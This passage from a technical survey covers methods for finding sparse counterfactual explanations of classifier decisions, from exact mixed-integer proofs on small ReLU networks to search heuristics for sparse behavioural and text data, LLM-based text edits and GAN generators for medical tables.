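A ReLU network is linear except that each unit can be on or off. This makes it possible to write the search as a mixed-integer program, which minimises a linear formula subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The encoding has four parts:

1. For each ReLU unit, let z be the value it receives, a the value it outputs, and l and u limits between which z must lie (l negative, u positive). Add a binary variable δ, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and require a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ u · δ and a ≤ z − l · (1 − δ). If δ is 1, the first and last inequalities force a to equal z. If δ is 0, the second and third force a to be 0.
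2. Require the network's output to be on the desired side of the threshold.
3. For each feature that may change, add a binary variable cᵢ and require −M · cᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ − xᵢ ≤ M · cᵢ, where M is the largest possible change. If cᵢ is 0, the feature keeps its original value.
4. Minimise the sum of the cᵢ, which is the size of the changed set.

Consider a network with three yes/no inputs and one ReLU unit that outputs class 1 when ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ is at least 1. For the factual input (1, 0, 0), the unit receives 0 and outputs 0, so the total is 0 and the class is 0. The unit can receive anything from −1 to 1, which gives l = −1 and u = 1. The program is to minimise c₁ + c₂ + c₃ subject to

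a ≥ x₁′ + x₂′ − 1, a ≥ 0, a ≤ δ, a ≤ x₁′ + x₂′ − δ

a + x₃′ ≥ 1

1 − x₁′ ≤ c₁, x₂′ ≤ c₂, x₃′ ≤ c₃

with every variable except a restricted to 0 or 1. The last line is short because x₁ can only fall and the other two can only rise. Changing x₂ alone is enough, since the unit then receives 1 and outputs 1. Changing x₃ alone is also enough, because it adds 1 directly. Changing x₁ alone leaves the total at 0.

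A solver can prove that one change is the minimum without going through these cases. It first allows the binary variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and cannot raise the minimum. Here the relaxed minimum is 0.5, with x₃′, a and δ all equal to 0.5. Since no counterfactual can change half a feature, at least one feature must change, and a solution with exactly one change completes the proof. In larger problems, a gap usually remains between the relaxed minimum and the best solution found so far. The solver then picks a binary variable, solves the relaxed problem with that variable fixed at 0 and at 1, and keeps branching in this way until the gap closes. In the worst case, it has to branch on every unit and every feature.

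### Proofs on 20 units

In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) brought this approach from research on adversarial examples to counterfactual explanations. Earlier work had used logic solvers, which might never finish on a network of 20 units. Mohammadi and colleagues ran their main tests on networks of the same size, with two layers of 10 ReLU units. The datasets were Adult, a census table with 51 inputs; COMPAS, a table with 7 inputs for predicting whether defendants will reoffend; and a credit table with 20 inputs. In each setting they explained 500 decisions, minimising in turn the number of changed features and the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances (ℓ∞ is the largest single change). Their solver was much faster than the logic solver and found counterfactuals in some settings where the logic solver could not.

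The speed depends heavily on the limits l and u, because loose limits make the relaxed problem a poor approximation. Limits calculated layer by layer from the worst case quickly become loose. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 2. One unit adds them, another adds their negatives, and a third adds the two results. Leaving out the ReLUs, the first two units range from −2 to 4 and from −4 to 2, so the worst-case range of the third is −6 to 6, even though its value is always 0. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore solve two small optimisation problems for each unit to find its lowest and highest values, taking the earlier layers into account. If both limits have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off and needs no binary variable. One version of their method first looks for a counterfactual within a tiny distance and doubles the distance until it finds one, because the limits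 are tighter in a small neighbourhood.

On the two-layer networks, the solver was also faster than DiCE, which here searched by gradient descent, and found closer counterfactuals. This comparison used the ℓ1 distance, the only one DiCE supports. The solver explained every decision, while DiCE failed on 2 of the 500 in the Adult table. As the networks grew larger, the solver's running time increased faster than DiCE's on the credit and Adult tables.

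Deeper networks also caused failures. An exact method should always return a counterfactual if one exists, but on COMPAS networks of increasing depth, the version with the doubling distance returned one in an average of only 93.7 percent of cases. The version that minimises the distance directly returned one in 99.1 percent of cases, and DiCE in 96.4 percent. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the solver's failures to numerical instability in long chains of nested inequalities. A proof from such a solver is therefore reliable only if the solver's arithmetic is accurate.

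### Searching only regions that contain data

The encoding needs one binary variable per unit, so a network with six layers of 200 units needs 1,200. *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2024) tested the full encoding on six-layer networks, using 20 people from each of three tables and allowing 60 seconds per person. With 50 units per layer, the solver returned counterfactuals that were far from the best, with an average ℓ2 distance of 1.90 on Adult when 0.36 was possible. With 100 or 200 units per layer, it returned no counterfactuals.

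Their remedy is to search within regions of the input space where the ReLU network is linear. Each region corresponds to one feasible pattern of on and off units, and with that pattern fixed, the search needs no binary variables for the units. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so Tsiourvas and colleagues search only "live" regions, which contain at least one data point that the network puts in the desired class. In their experiments, they searched the five live regions whose data points were closest to the factual input.

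This took less than a second per person with 50 units per layer and 15 to 19 seconds with 200. The counterfactuals were close in ℓ2 distance but not always sparse. With the largest network, on a credit dataset with 34 inputs, they changed 18.6 features on average. Tsiourvas and colleagues then added the binary variables cᵢ and required their sum to be at most two. Every counterfactual now changed exactly two features, and the average distance rose only from 0.56 to 0.63.

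The search can miss a smaller change in a region without data. In the three-input network, suppose the factual input is (0, 0, 0) and the only data point of class 1 is (1, 1, 0). Changing x₃ alone would be enough, but the resulting input, (0, 0, 1), lies in the region where the unit is off. The data point lies in the region where the unit is on, and every counterfactual there changes at least two features, so the search would return two changes as the best answer. Tsiourvas and colleagues prove that the probability of missing the best live region falls exponentially with the number of regions searched, but their proof doesn't cover the regions they exclude.

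In return, the counterfactuals resemble real data more often. On Adult, with 200 units per layer, 20 percent of them were outliers according to the local outlier factor, compared with 65 percent for DiCE. Tsiourvas and colleagues also expressed a limit on this factor as mixed-integer constraints, so that the solver enforces plausibility during the search. This reduced the share of outliers to 10 percent, but the test covered only 20 people, so the improvement is a difference of two people.

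*PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) keeps the guarantee by listing every linear region of the network, cutting the regions along the decision boundary, and finding the nearest point on the other side. The networks tested had three layers of seven units, and the search took about a minute per person on the Adult dataset. The method guarantees the smallest ℓ2 distance, but not the fewest changed features. On a loan dataset, the nearest counterfactuals were only 0.015 away on average but changed 64 features.

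To make counterfactuals sparse, Villani and colleagues choose a few features beforehand, by hand or with a measure of importance, and hold the rest fixed. The counterfactuals then changed 3.0 features on average, but the method found a valid one in only 86.8 percent of cases, because the network sometimes predicts the same class whatever values the chosen features take. COGS, another method for sparse counterfactuals, changed 3.4 features and always found a valid counterfactual. The sparse version is proven minimal only for the chosen features, so a different choice might need fewer changes.

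### Changes that guarantee a new decision

In November 2026, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, used the same kind of encoding to prove something weaker about the number of changes and something stronger about their effect. Their running example is the logical formula that our small network computes: the class is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), they distinguish three kinds of explanation:

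- A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the class while all the others keep their values, provided that no smaller set inside it can do so. There are two here, {x₂} and {x₃}.
- An abductive explanation is a set of features whose present values guarantee the present class whatever happens to the others, again with no feature to spare. The only one is {x₂, x₃}, because the class stays at 0 as long as both are 0.
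- A conjunctive counterfactual explanation consists of a contrastive explanation, the new values, and a support, which is a set of features that must keep their old values. One is "change x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1", which gives class 1 whatever x₃ is. Another is "change x₃ to 1", which needs no support.

The support gets around Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility result. A conjunctive explanation can guarantee the new class because it includes both new values and old values that have to stay.

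To find the changed set, Ignatiev and colleagues start with all features free to change and go through them one at a time. For each feature, the solver checks whether the class can still change if this feature, too, must keep its original value. If so, the feature stays fixed at that value. In the example, x₁ can be fixed because x₂ could still change the class, and then x₂ can be fixed because x₃ could. Fixing x₃ as well would leave nothing to change, so the result is {x₃}. Going through the features in reverse order gives {x₂}. A second pass finds the support by checking which unchanged features could vary without undoing the new class.

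This procedure guarantees that every change is necessary, but not that the set of changes is the smallest possible. If it starts with x₃ at the input (0, 0, 0) from before, it fixes x₃ at 0, because setting both x₁ and x₂ to 1 would still change the class. It then returns a counterfactual that changes both x₁ and x₂, although changing x₃ alone would have been enough. Blanc and colleagues call such a counterfactual minimal but not optimal.

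Ignatiev and colleagues trained a ReLU network on each of 21 tables with 7 to 60 features. The networks had hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and between 273 and 1,121 parameters. The procedure explained all 3,755 decisions they gave it, taking an average of 0.310 seconds per decision on a laptop (median 0.076, maximum 28). The explanations changed between 1 and 25 features, with an average of 2.06 and a median of 1.

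They compared these sets with counterfactuals from three other methods. DiCE drew random candidates in this experiment and then pruned the changes. Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances from the factual input until the class changes, and then also undoes unnecessary changes. The third was the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues. The results for the ReLU networks were:

| Method | Valid counterfactuals (of 3,755) | Features changed | Formal method, same cases | Formal method changed no more (%) | Average seconds |
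|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 79.9 | 0.41 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 | 1.88 | 97.2 | 27.6 |
| 2017 method | 3,357 | 20.12 | 1.98 | 99.7 | 4.16 |

Ignatiev and colleagues ran the same comparison on XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. The formal method changed 1.97 features on average and took an average of 2.1 seconds. DiCE changed 2.31 features, Growing Spheres 3.51 and the 2017 method 20.59.

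The large gap to the 2017 method is unsurprising, because that method minimises a weighted ℓ1 distance, which many tiny changes barely increase. DiCE is a stronger competitor. On the networks, it changed about as many features on average as the formal method, and it changed fewer in a fifth of the cases, which proves that the formal method had not found the smallest set of changed features in those cases. On a table of DNA sequences with 58 features, DiCE changed 4.2 features on average and the formal method changed 6.1.

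The sets of features that DiCE changed were not always minimal either. For each DiCE counterfactual, Ignatiev and colleagues computed an abductive explanation, which is a set of feature values sufficient for the new class. On the ReLU networks, 9.2 percent of these explanations left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so restoring that feature to its original value would have kept the new class.

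The guarantee of a new decision is also weaker for networks than for trees. For networks, the support contained an average of 20.6 features, out of an average of 27 per table. In 22 percent of cases, no feature was free to vary, so the guarantee covered only the single counterfactual. Choosing new values further from the decision boundary reduced this to 12 percent. For tree models, the support contained an average of 8.2 features, and only 0.2 percent of the explanations covered a single point. To keep the guarantee, a person who follows the advice from a network would usually have to leave most of their other circumstances unchanged.

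Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list every counterfactual with the fewest possible changes, but only for the tree models, because continuous inputs to a network can give infinitely many. Even with trees, 428 of the 3,755 searches reached the five-minute limit.

### Larger networks

In October 2026, Pal and colleagues tested both of Mohammadi and colleagues' exact mixed-integer methods on larger ReLU networks, with two, four or eight layers of 64 units. The four tables had between 10 and 108 inputs after encoding, and the time limit was 60 seconds. The solvers proved the minimum distance in 3,448 of 5,400 searches, or 64 percent. With eight layers, they finished only a small, easy subset. The experiment used ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, so it doesn't show how often a solver could prove the smallest number of changes.

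DASH, Pal and colleagues' own method, does not prove that its answer is the smallest change. It tries steps along single features and along the network's gradients, and keeps the most promising points for the next round. In 82.7 percent of the searches with a proven minimum, it found a counterfactual within 1 percent of that distance, and its median running time over all the tabular searches was 0.061 seconds. A fast search can therefore come very close to the best answer, at least on problems that are easy enough for an exact solver. Only the exact solver could prove that no permitted change would alter the decision, which it did for four combinations of person and network.

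The number of units is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of inputs, at least for proofs that no change is superfluous. Ignatiev and colleagues' first pass needs one solver call per feature, about 28 on average, and each call took roughly two milliseconds on networks with 24 hidden units. At that speed, the 784 calls for a 784-pixel image would take about 1.6 seconds. But each added unit can double the work of a call in the worst case. Finding the smallest number of changes also gets harder with more inputs, because each one adds a binary variable to the program.

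Pal and colleagues also tried MNIST, with a network of eight layers of 256 units, but used only heuristic methods there. Mohammadi and colleagues, in their main tests, proved the smallest number of changes for networks with 20 hidden units and at most 51 inputs, far fewer than the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

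## Documents and web records: searching for the few entries that matter

Classifiers for documents and online behaviour have far more inputs than the networks in those proofs. A classifier that predicts a person's gender from the films they have watched needs a column for every film in the catalogue, and one that uses Facebook Likes needs a column for every page. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, explained the decisions of classifiers with 1,682 to 190,991 columns. The median explanation changed between one and five entries, depending on the dataset, and the median search took less than four seconds with each of their three methods. For neural networks, these methods don't guarantee that an explanation uses the fewest possible changes.

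### Removing only what is present

The tables are wide but almost empty. On the dating site LibimSeTi, with 166,353 columns, the people in the tests had about 227 entries each. On Flickr, with 190,991 columns, the people tested had two or three each.

Ramon and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation for such data as a set of nonzero entries whose removal changes the predicted class. Removing an entry means setting it to zero, as if the person had never watched a film or the document did not contain a word. In their example, a classifier predicts that a user called Sam is male, and the explanation is that the prediction would change if he had not watched *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission Impossible*.

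This search only removes entries, whereas Dhurandhar and colleagues' pertinent negatives could only add strokes to a digit. It therefore misses any explanation that depends on adding an entry, such as a film that would have changed the prediction if it had been on Sam's list.

In return, the search becomes much smaller. There are about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose six of the 3,706 films in the Movielens 1m dataset, but only 1.3 million ways to choose six of the 34 films that one user had watched. An earlier version of the study, *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019), includes an exhaustive search for this user, which tried each film alone, then every pair, and so on. It still took almost two hours to find six films whose removal changed the predicted gender. For a user with 151 films, the search ran out of memory after the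 sets of four.

### Best-first search

SEDC, which David Martens and Foster Provost introduced in 2014 to explain document classifications, tries only a small share of these sets. It uses the classifier's score as well as its class but needs no access to the weights. It works as follows:

1. Remove each present entry on its own and record the new score. If one of these removals changes the class, stop.
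2. Otherwise, take the set whose removal moves the score furthest towards the other class. At first this is a single entry.
3. Enlarge that set by each of the remaining entries in turn, and record the score that results from removing each enlarged set.
4. If one of the enlarged sets changes the class, stop. If not, return to step 2 and choose among all the sets tried so far, except those already enlarged.

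Step 2 considers all earlier sets, so the search can drop a set that looked promising and return to another. If it never backtracks, six rounds for the user with 34 films require 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 189 scores, while exhaustive search may require 1.7 million.

The classifier for that user was a logistic regression. Because it is linear, removing entries in order of contribution, largest first, always gives the smallest possible set. This is not guaranteed with a neural network. Ramon and colleagues also limited the search to 50 rounds, 30 removed entries and five minutes.

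### Removal in order of importance

Their own two methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C, fix the order of removal in advance. They build on LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that score how important each feature was to a single decision. Both make altered copies of the factual input with some of its entries missing (5,000 copies in this study) and run the classifier on each one. They then fit a linear formula to the resulting scores:

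g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here m is the number of entries present in the factual input, zⱼ is 1 if a copy still has entry j and 0 if it doesn't, and φⱼ is the importance of that entry.

LIME and SHAP differ mainly in how they choose the copies and how much each copy counts in the fit. With LIME, copies that are more similar to the factual input count more. With SHAP, a copy that keeps s of the m entries has the weight

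(m − 1) / (C(m, s) · s · (m − s))

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s entries from m. The weight is largest for copies that lack almost nothing or almost everything. It makes φⱼ an estimate of the Shapley value, which is the average amount that entry j adds to the score over all the orders in which one could add the entries.

LIME-C and SHAP-C remove the entry with the highest importance, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until the class changes. They stop after 30 entries, or earlier if only entries with negative importance are left. Because the copies are random, two runs can produce different explanations, while SEDC always produces the same one.

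### Results on thirteen datasets

Ten of the datasets record behaviour and three contain text. Ramon and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each behavioural dataset. For text they used linear and nonlinear support vector machines, an older type of classifier. They explained up to 300 decisions for each model on each dataset.

On average, SEDC explained 99.3 percent of the linear models' decisions, LIME-C 98.6 percent and SHAP-C 97.3 percent. For the nonlinear models, the averages were 88.7, 92.7 and 90.6 percent. The table gives the nonlinear results for six of the datasets. Each cell with three numbers lists SEDC, LIME-C and SHAP-C in that order, and the last two columns contain medians.

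| Dataset | Columns | Entries present | Decisions explained (%) | Entries removed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (text) | 41,356 | 63 | 100 / 98.9 / 100 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.10 / 1.94 / 2.39 |
| Movielens 1m | 3,706 | 153 | 89.7 / 95.7 / 95.7 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 0.35 / 0.72 / 2.49 |
| Facebook | 122,924 | 85 | 70.3 / 93.7 / 90.0 | 4.5 / 4 / 4.4 | 0.17 / 0.39 / 0.95 |
| LibimSeTi | 166,353 | 227 | 77.3 / 91.3 / 89.7 | 2.5 / 3 / 3 | 0.84 / 0.71 / 1.18 |
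| Fraud | 107,345 | 14 | 100 / 100 / 75 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.02 / 0.65 / 0.05 |
| Flickr | 190,991 | 3 | 28.7 / 28.7 / 28.7 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.00 / 0.24 / 0.01 |

The number of columns hardly affects search time. Movielens 1m has the fewest columns of the six data sets, but its users have many entries, and searches on it took longer than on Facebook or Flickr. SEDC's time also depends on how many entries it has to remove. On LibimSeTi, a quarter of SEDC's searches took more than about 3.5 seconds, while LIME-C's times varied little.

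Easy decisions alone do not explain the small sets, since a baseline that removed entries at random, keeping any removal that lowered the score, needed a median of 22 removals on LibimSeTi and 9.5 on Facebook. However, the set sizes cover only decisions that all the methods could explain, so they exclude those on which SEDC failed.

On Flickr, all three methods failed equally often. The likely reason is that each person has about three entries, and the network often predicts the same class for a person with none, so no removal can change the prediction. SHAP-C's failures on the fraud data happened because its linear formula gave every entry an importance of zero. Increasing the number of copies from 5,000 to 7,000 raised the share of explained decisions to 100 percent.

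SEDC's failures on the other datasets came from the limit of 50 rounds. For some people, no single removal changed the network's score, so SEDC picked its first entry at random. After a few bad picks, it ran out of rounds.

### Greedy removal and pruning

Suppose a document's score depends on three words and equals 2 · max(a, b) + 1.5 · c, where each letter is 1 if that word is present and 0 otherwise. The document stays in its class while the score is at least 1.9. The words a and b could be synonyms, because either one adds as much to the score as both together.

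| Words removed | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5 | original |
| a, or b | 3.5 | original |
| c | 2 | original |
| a and c, or b and c | 2 | original |
| a and b | 1.5 | new |
| a, b and c | 0 | new |

Plain greedy removal always takes out the word that lowers the score most. It starts with c, which brings the score down to 2. Removing a or b next makes no difference, so it picks one of them, and the class changes only when it removes the last word. It removes all three words, although removing a and b would have been enough.

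SEDC returns the same three words. After trying c, it adds words to the pairs that contain c, since removing either pair leaves a score of 2, lower than the 3.5 left by removing a or b alone. If it kept going, it would return to a alone and find the pair a and b, but Ramon and colleagues' version stops at the first explanation. SHAP-C also fails, because it too removes c first. The exact Shapley value of c is 1.5, while a and b each have a value of 1, since each adds 2 to the score if it comes before the other and nothing if it comes after.

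The same example suggests why SEDC had trouble with the Facebook network. Removing one of two synonyms doesn't change the score, and someone with 85 Likes may have many that are interchangeable. LIME-C's random copies lack many entries at once, so both synonyms are sometimes missing together and the score changes. This is probably why LIME-C succeeded more often.

Pruning corrects the three-word answer. It starts from the document without a, b and c and puts the words back one at a time. With c back, the score is 1.5 and the document keeps its new class, so c can stay in the document. Putting back a or b as well returns the score to 3.5 and the document to its original class, so both must stay out. Trying the words in any order gives the same result, the pair a and b.

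Pruning takes one run of the classifier per removed entry, or at most 30 runs in Ramon and colleagues' tests, but none of their three methods includes it. Pruning can only shrink the set it starts from, so it cannot find a smaller set that lies outside that one, just as Ignatiev and colleagues' procedure missed the single change to x₃.

### Replacement values for tables

Removal works for words and Likes because zero means that the word or Like is absent. Setting an income to zero makes it very low rather than missing, so a search on an ordinary table has to find replacement values.

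DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, finds counterfactuals by gradient descent. Its objective combines validity and proximity with a diversity term, so that the several counterfactuals it produces for one person offer different options. Gradient descent tends to change many numbers slightly, so DiCE then returns numerical features that changed only a little to their original values, as long as the counterfactual stays in the new class. Because this step reverses only small changes, it can leave a large but unnecessary one in place.

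*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) copies feature values from a real case instead of inventing them. It finds the training example closest to the factual input among those the model correctly puts in another class, then copies that neighbour's values into the input one at a time until the class changes. The search always succeeds, because copying every value reproduces the neighbour itself. If a refused applicant differs from an approved one in income, age and job, copying the income might be enough.

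The method has four versions. One returns the neighbour itself, and the others choose which value to copy next to favour sparsity, proximity or plausibility. On 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues found that more plausible counterfactuals were less sparse or further from the factual input. The sparsity version searches much as SEDC does, so it can fail in the same way. If the neighbour contained none of the words a, b and c, it would copy the absence of c first and end up copying all three.

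A version of SEDC for tables replaces a numerical feature's value with the average and a categorical feature's value with the most common one. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, instead take replacement values from people in the opposite class, and look for the smallest number of replacements that changes the decision. They warn that the result may be absurd. A 21-year-old loan applicant with a three-year credit history might be told that a 15-year history would have been enough, which changes only one feature but would have required borrowing from the age of six. To get closer values, they divide the opposite class into clusters and use the centre of the nearest one.

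They compared the two versions with DiCE and Growing Spheres, the sampling method from the previous chapter. On the Adult census data, with a logistic regression, the average numbers of changed features were:

| Method | Features changed |
|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 14 |
| DiCE | 2.19 |
| Averages of the opposite class | 1.18 |
| Centre of the nearest cluster | 1.34 |

Adult has 14 features before encoding, so Growing Spheres changed every one of them. It also changed every feature on at least five of the other six tables. The original method includes a step that undoes unnecessary changes, and that step would be unlikely to leave every feature changed on so many tables. The software library that Sun and colleagues used may therefore have left it out. If so, the gap between 14 and 2.19 illustrates how much undoing changes after a search can reduce their number, but it doesn't measure the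 effect of that step because DiCE and Growing Spheres differ in too many other ways.

The explanations with the fewest changes also had the most extreme changes. On Adult, the largest change to a numerical feature averaged 22.6 standard deviations with averages of the opposite class and 2.9 with cluster centres, which changed only 0.16 more features. Sun and colleagues measured plausibility by the log-likelihood of each counterfactual under a model of the opposite class, where higher is better. The median was −24,752 for DiCE and 345 for Growing Spheres. DiCE's figure and margin of error are identical, to the second decimal, to those for averages of the opposite class, so one of the two results may be a copying mistake. But Furman and colleagues also found that DiCE's sparse counterfactuals lie in regions with less real data.

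### L2C on 2,136 words

The methods so far begin a new search for every input. Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*, instead train two networks once and use them for all inputs, an approach that other researchers have taken further on medical data. Their method, L2C, first divides each numerical feature into a few ranges, so that every feature is a choice among categories. One network gives the probability of each new category, and the other gives the probability πᵢ that feature i changes at all. During training, the two networks minimise

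classification loss + α · Σ πᵢ

where the loss is low if the counterfactual gets the desired class, and the sum is the expected number of changes. To explain a decision, L2C draws from these probabilities, and each new draw can give a different counterfactual.

On four small tables, with 34 to 109 inputs after encoding, every counterfactual L2C produced was valid, and a set of 100 took 30 to 90 milliseconds per person. Vo and colleagues then tried L2C on an email spam dataset with 2,136 inputs, one for each word in the vocabulary. Validity fell to 87 percent and the time rose to 13 seconds per email. For some emails, L2C couldn't find enough valid counterfactuals within the five-minute limit.

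Emails are as sparse as the data in Ramon and colleagues' study, but L2C doesn't use this sparsity. Its networks assign probabilities to all 2,136 words, including those an email doesn't contain, while SEDC would search only the words in the email. Vo and colleagues argue that DiCE would be even slower on text because it alters features individually, but they did not run it on the emails.

They also don't report how many words L2C changed. On the Adult table, with a neural network, L2C left 46 percent of the features unchanged, compared with 89 percent for a version of DiCE that searches at random. L2C took 444 seconds for the whole test set, while DiCE took 12,332, and L2C's counterfactuals were more varied. Making counterfactuals more varied tends to make them less sparse here, since 100 counterfactuals that each change one or two features can't differ much.

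Vo and colleagues' reason for explaining a spam filter is also unusual. They imagine an attacker who wants to know which word to remove to get a spam email through. An explanation that served this purpose would be an adversarial example, even if it changed only one word.

### Deleting words and rewriting sentences

The support vector machines in Ramon and colleagues' study treat a document as a list of weighted words, without word order, endings or common words such as "the". Removing a word leaves a shorter list, which is still a normal input. But neural networks such as BERT, a language model that many researchers have adapted for classification, process words in context. If we delete "liked" from "I liked the movie" and BERT's classification changes, the broken grammar of "I the movie" may be the cause. The deletion also doesn't show what a negative review would look like. Replacing "liked"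 with "hated" still changes only one word, but it produces a negative review that a person might write.

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five ways of making such edits on two BERT classifiers with 110 million parameters each, using 1,000 examples per task. One classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other, trained on the QNLI dataset, predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

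Two of the methods replace individual words or word fragments and may alter at most 30 percent of the text. HotFlip, originally a way to attack classifiers, uses the classifier's gradients to estimate which replacements would change the score most. It considers the whole vocabulary, so the replacement may make no sense in the sentence. CLOSS has a language model propose words that fit the context, then uses gradients and Shapley values to choose among them.

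The other three let a language model write the new text. Polyjuice uses a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and altered sentences. FIZLE prompts a general-purpose model, in this case GPT-4-Turbo, either to write a counterfactual directly (the simple version) or to name the important words first and then edit as few of them as possible (the guided version).

In the table below, similarity runs from 0 to 1 and falls as more edits are needed to turn one text into the other. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the new text, so lower values suggest more natural language. Each cell shows the result for film reviews first, then the result for questions.

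| Method | Valid (%) | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63 / 88 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 653 / 132 |
| CLOSS | 96 / 99 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 489 / 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35 / 39 | 0.53 / 0.69 | 139 / 80 |
| FIZLE, simple | 88 / 42 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 277 / 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85 / 26 | 0.72 / 0.85 | 312 / 80 |

The language models wrote more natural text than the replacement methods on both tasks, but their edits changed the class less often than CLOSS's did. Polyjuice had the lowest perplexity on the reviews partly because it rewrote so much of them. McAleese and Keane don't give the perplexity of the original sentences, so it is hard to tell whether 277 is close to normal. Similarity is only a rough measure of sparsity, because it doesn't measure how many words changed.

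For film reviews, GPT-4-Turbo did well without access to the classifier's gradients. The words that make a review positive for a reader are mostly the ones that affect BERT's classification. This was no longer true on QNLI, where guided FIZLE stayed closer to the original text than the simple version, but only about a quarter of its edits changed the class. McAleese and Keane conclude that on some tasks one can't reliably tell which words affect the classification without the classifier's gradients. A failed edit can also reveal a classifier error, if the new sentence plainly no longer answers the question but BERT's classification stays the same.

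Models newer than GPT-4-Turbo would probably follow the instructions better, but their edits would still be guesses about which words BERT relies on. One remedy is to run the classifier on each edit and request another if the class hasn't changed. McAleese and Keane recommend using gradients to find where to edit and a language model to supply words that fit. Pruning such an edit is harder than pruning a list of Likes, because putting back one original word can make the new sentence ungrammatical.

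## Medical tables and sensor recordings: generators trained to change little

SEDC is fast on wide tables because most of their entries are zeros, which it can ignore. A table of measurements from medical scans has a meaningful number in every column, and any of them could go up or down. With 536 columns, there are 143,380 pairs to try, each with many possible new values. Gradient descent doesn't have to try each pair because every step adjusts all the columns, but it takes many steps, often from several starting points and with several values of λ. Pruning then requires another run of the classifier for each changed column, and the whole process has to be repeated for each patient.

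With a trained generator, gradient descent runs during training, adjusting the generator's weights on many examples. Each explanation then takes one pass through the generator. *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) explained 100 decisions in 0.12 seconds, while DiCE took more than 1,000 seconds. The generator in *AVCG* (2026) takes about 0.001 seconds per decision, compared with 0.04 seconds for a gradient search on the Adult table. *HyConEx* (2025) reports 0.003 seconds for a whole dataset on which the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues took 2,725 seconds. That dataset has only two features, so many separate searches can be slow even on a narrow table. These times exclude training.

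### Breast cancer treatment: 536 features and 288 patients

Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and some of them have a complete response, meaning that no cancer remains after the drugs. *SCGAN* (Zhou, Islam and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactuals to study which features of a patient predict this response. Of the 922 patients in the public dataset it used, only 288 had a recorded outcome, and 64 of those had a complete response. Each patient has 536 features. Most are measurements that software computes from magnetic resonance images, such as tumour texture, and the rest are clinical and molecular.

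SCGAN, short for Sparse CounteRGAN, is a generative adversarial network, which means that it trains two networks against each other. The generator G receives a patient's values x and returns a change for each of them, so the counterfactual is x + G(x). The discriminator D estimates the probability that a set of values belongs to a real patient. As D gets better at telling real patients from generated ones, G has to produce more realistic ones. The generator minimises

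log(1 − D(x + G(x))) + classification loss + γ · ‖G(x)‖₁ − λ · distance to the nearest earlier counterfactual

The first term falls as D rates the counterfactual more realistic. A generator trained on this term alone could return every patient unchanged, because an unaltered patient is already realistic. The second term, the classification loss, prevents this because it is low when the classifier being explained, which stays fixed, assigns the altered patient to the opposite class. The third term is the ℓ1 penalty, and the last rewards variety.

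Its predecessor, CounteRGAN, which Nemirovsky and colleagues published in 2020, had the same first two terms and a mixture of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties. CounteRGAN tends to change nearly every feature slightly. Zhou and colleagues dropped the squared penalty and added dropout to the discriminator, which switches off a random 90 percent of its units during training. A generator trained against an ordinary discriminator may settle on a narrow range of outputs that always pass as real, and dropout makes that harder. Zhou and colleagues also credit dropout with making the changes sparser, but the link is indirect because only the ℓ1 term penalizes changes.

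SCGAN also uses a mask that sets the change to zero for features such as age. CounteRGAN let these features change and then restored their original values, which can return the prediction to the original class. Because SCGAN applies the mask during training, its generator has to reach the new class by changing other features.

Zhou and colleagues generated 50 counterfactuals for each of five patients. They then removed features that largely duplicated others and repeated the experiment with the remaining 41.

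| Features | Method | Weight of the ℓ1 penalty | Valid (%) | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 536 | CounteRGAN | 0.02 | 67.6 | 426 |
| 536 | SCGAN | 0.02 | 95.6 | 306 |
| 536 | SCGAN | 0.2 | 92.4 | 133 |
| 41 | CounteRGAN | 0.02 | 66.0 | 27.9 |
| 41 | SCGAN | 0.02 | 100 | 30.0 |
| 41 | SCGAN | 2 | 92.4 | 17.5 |

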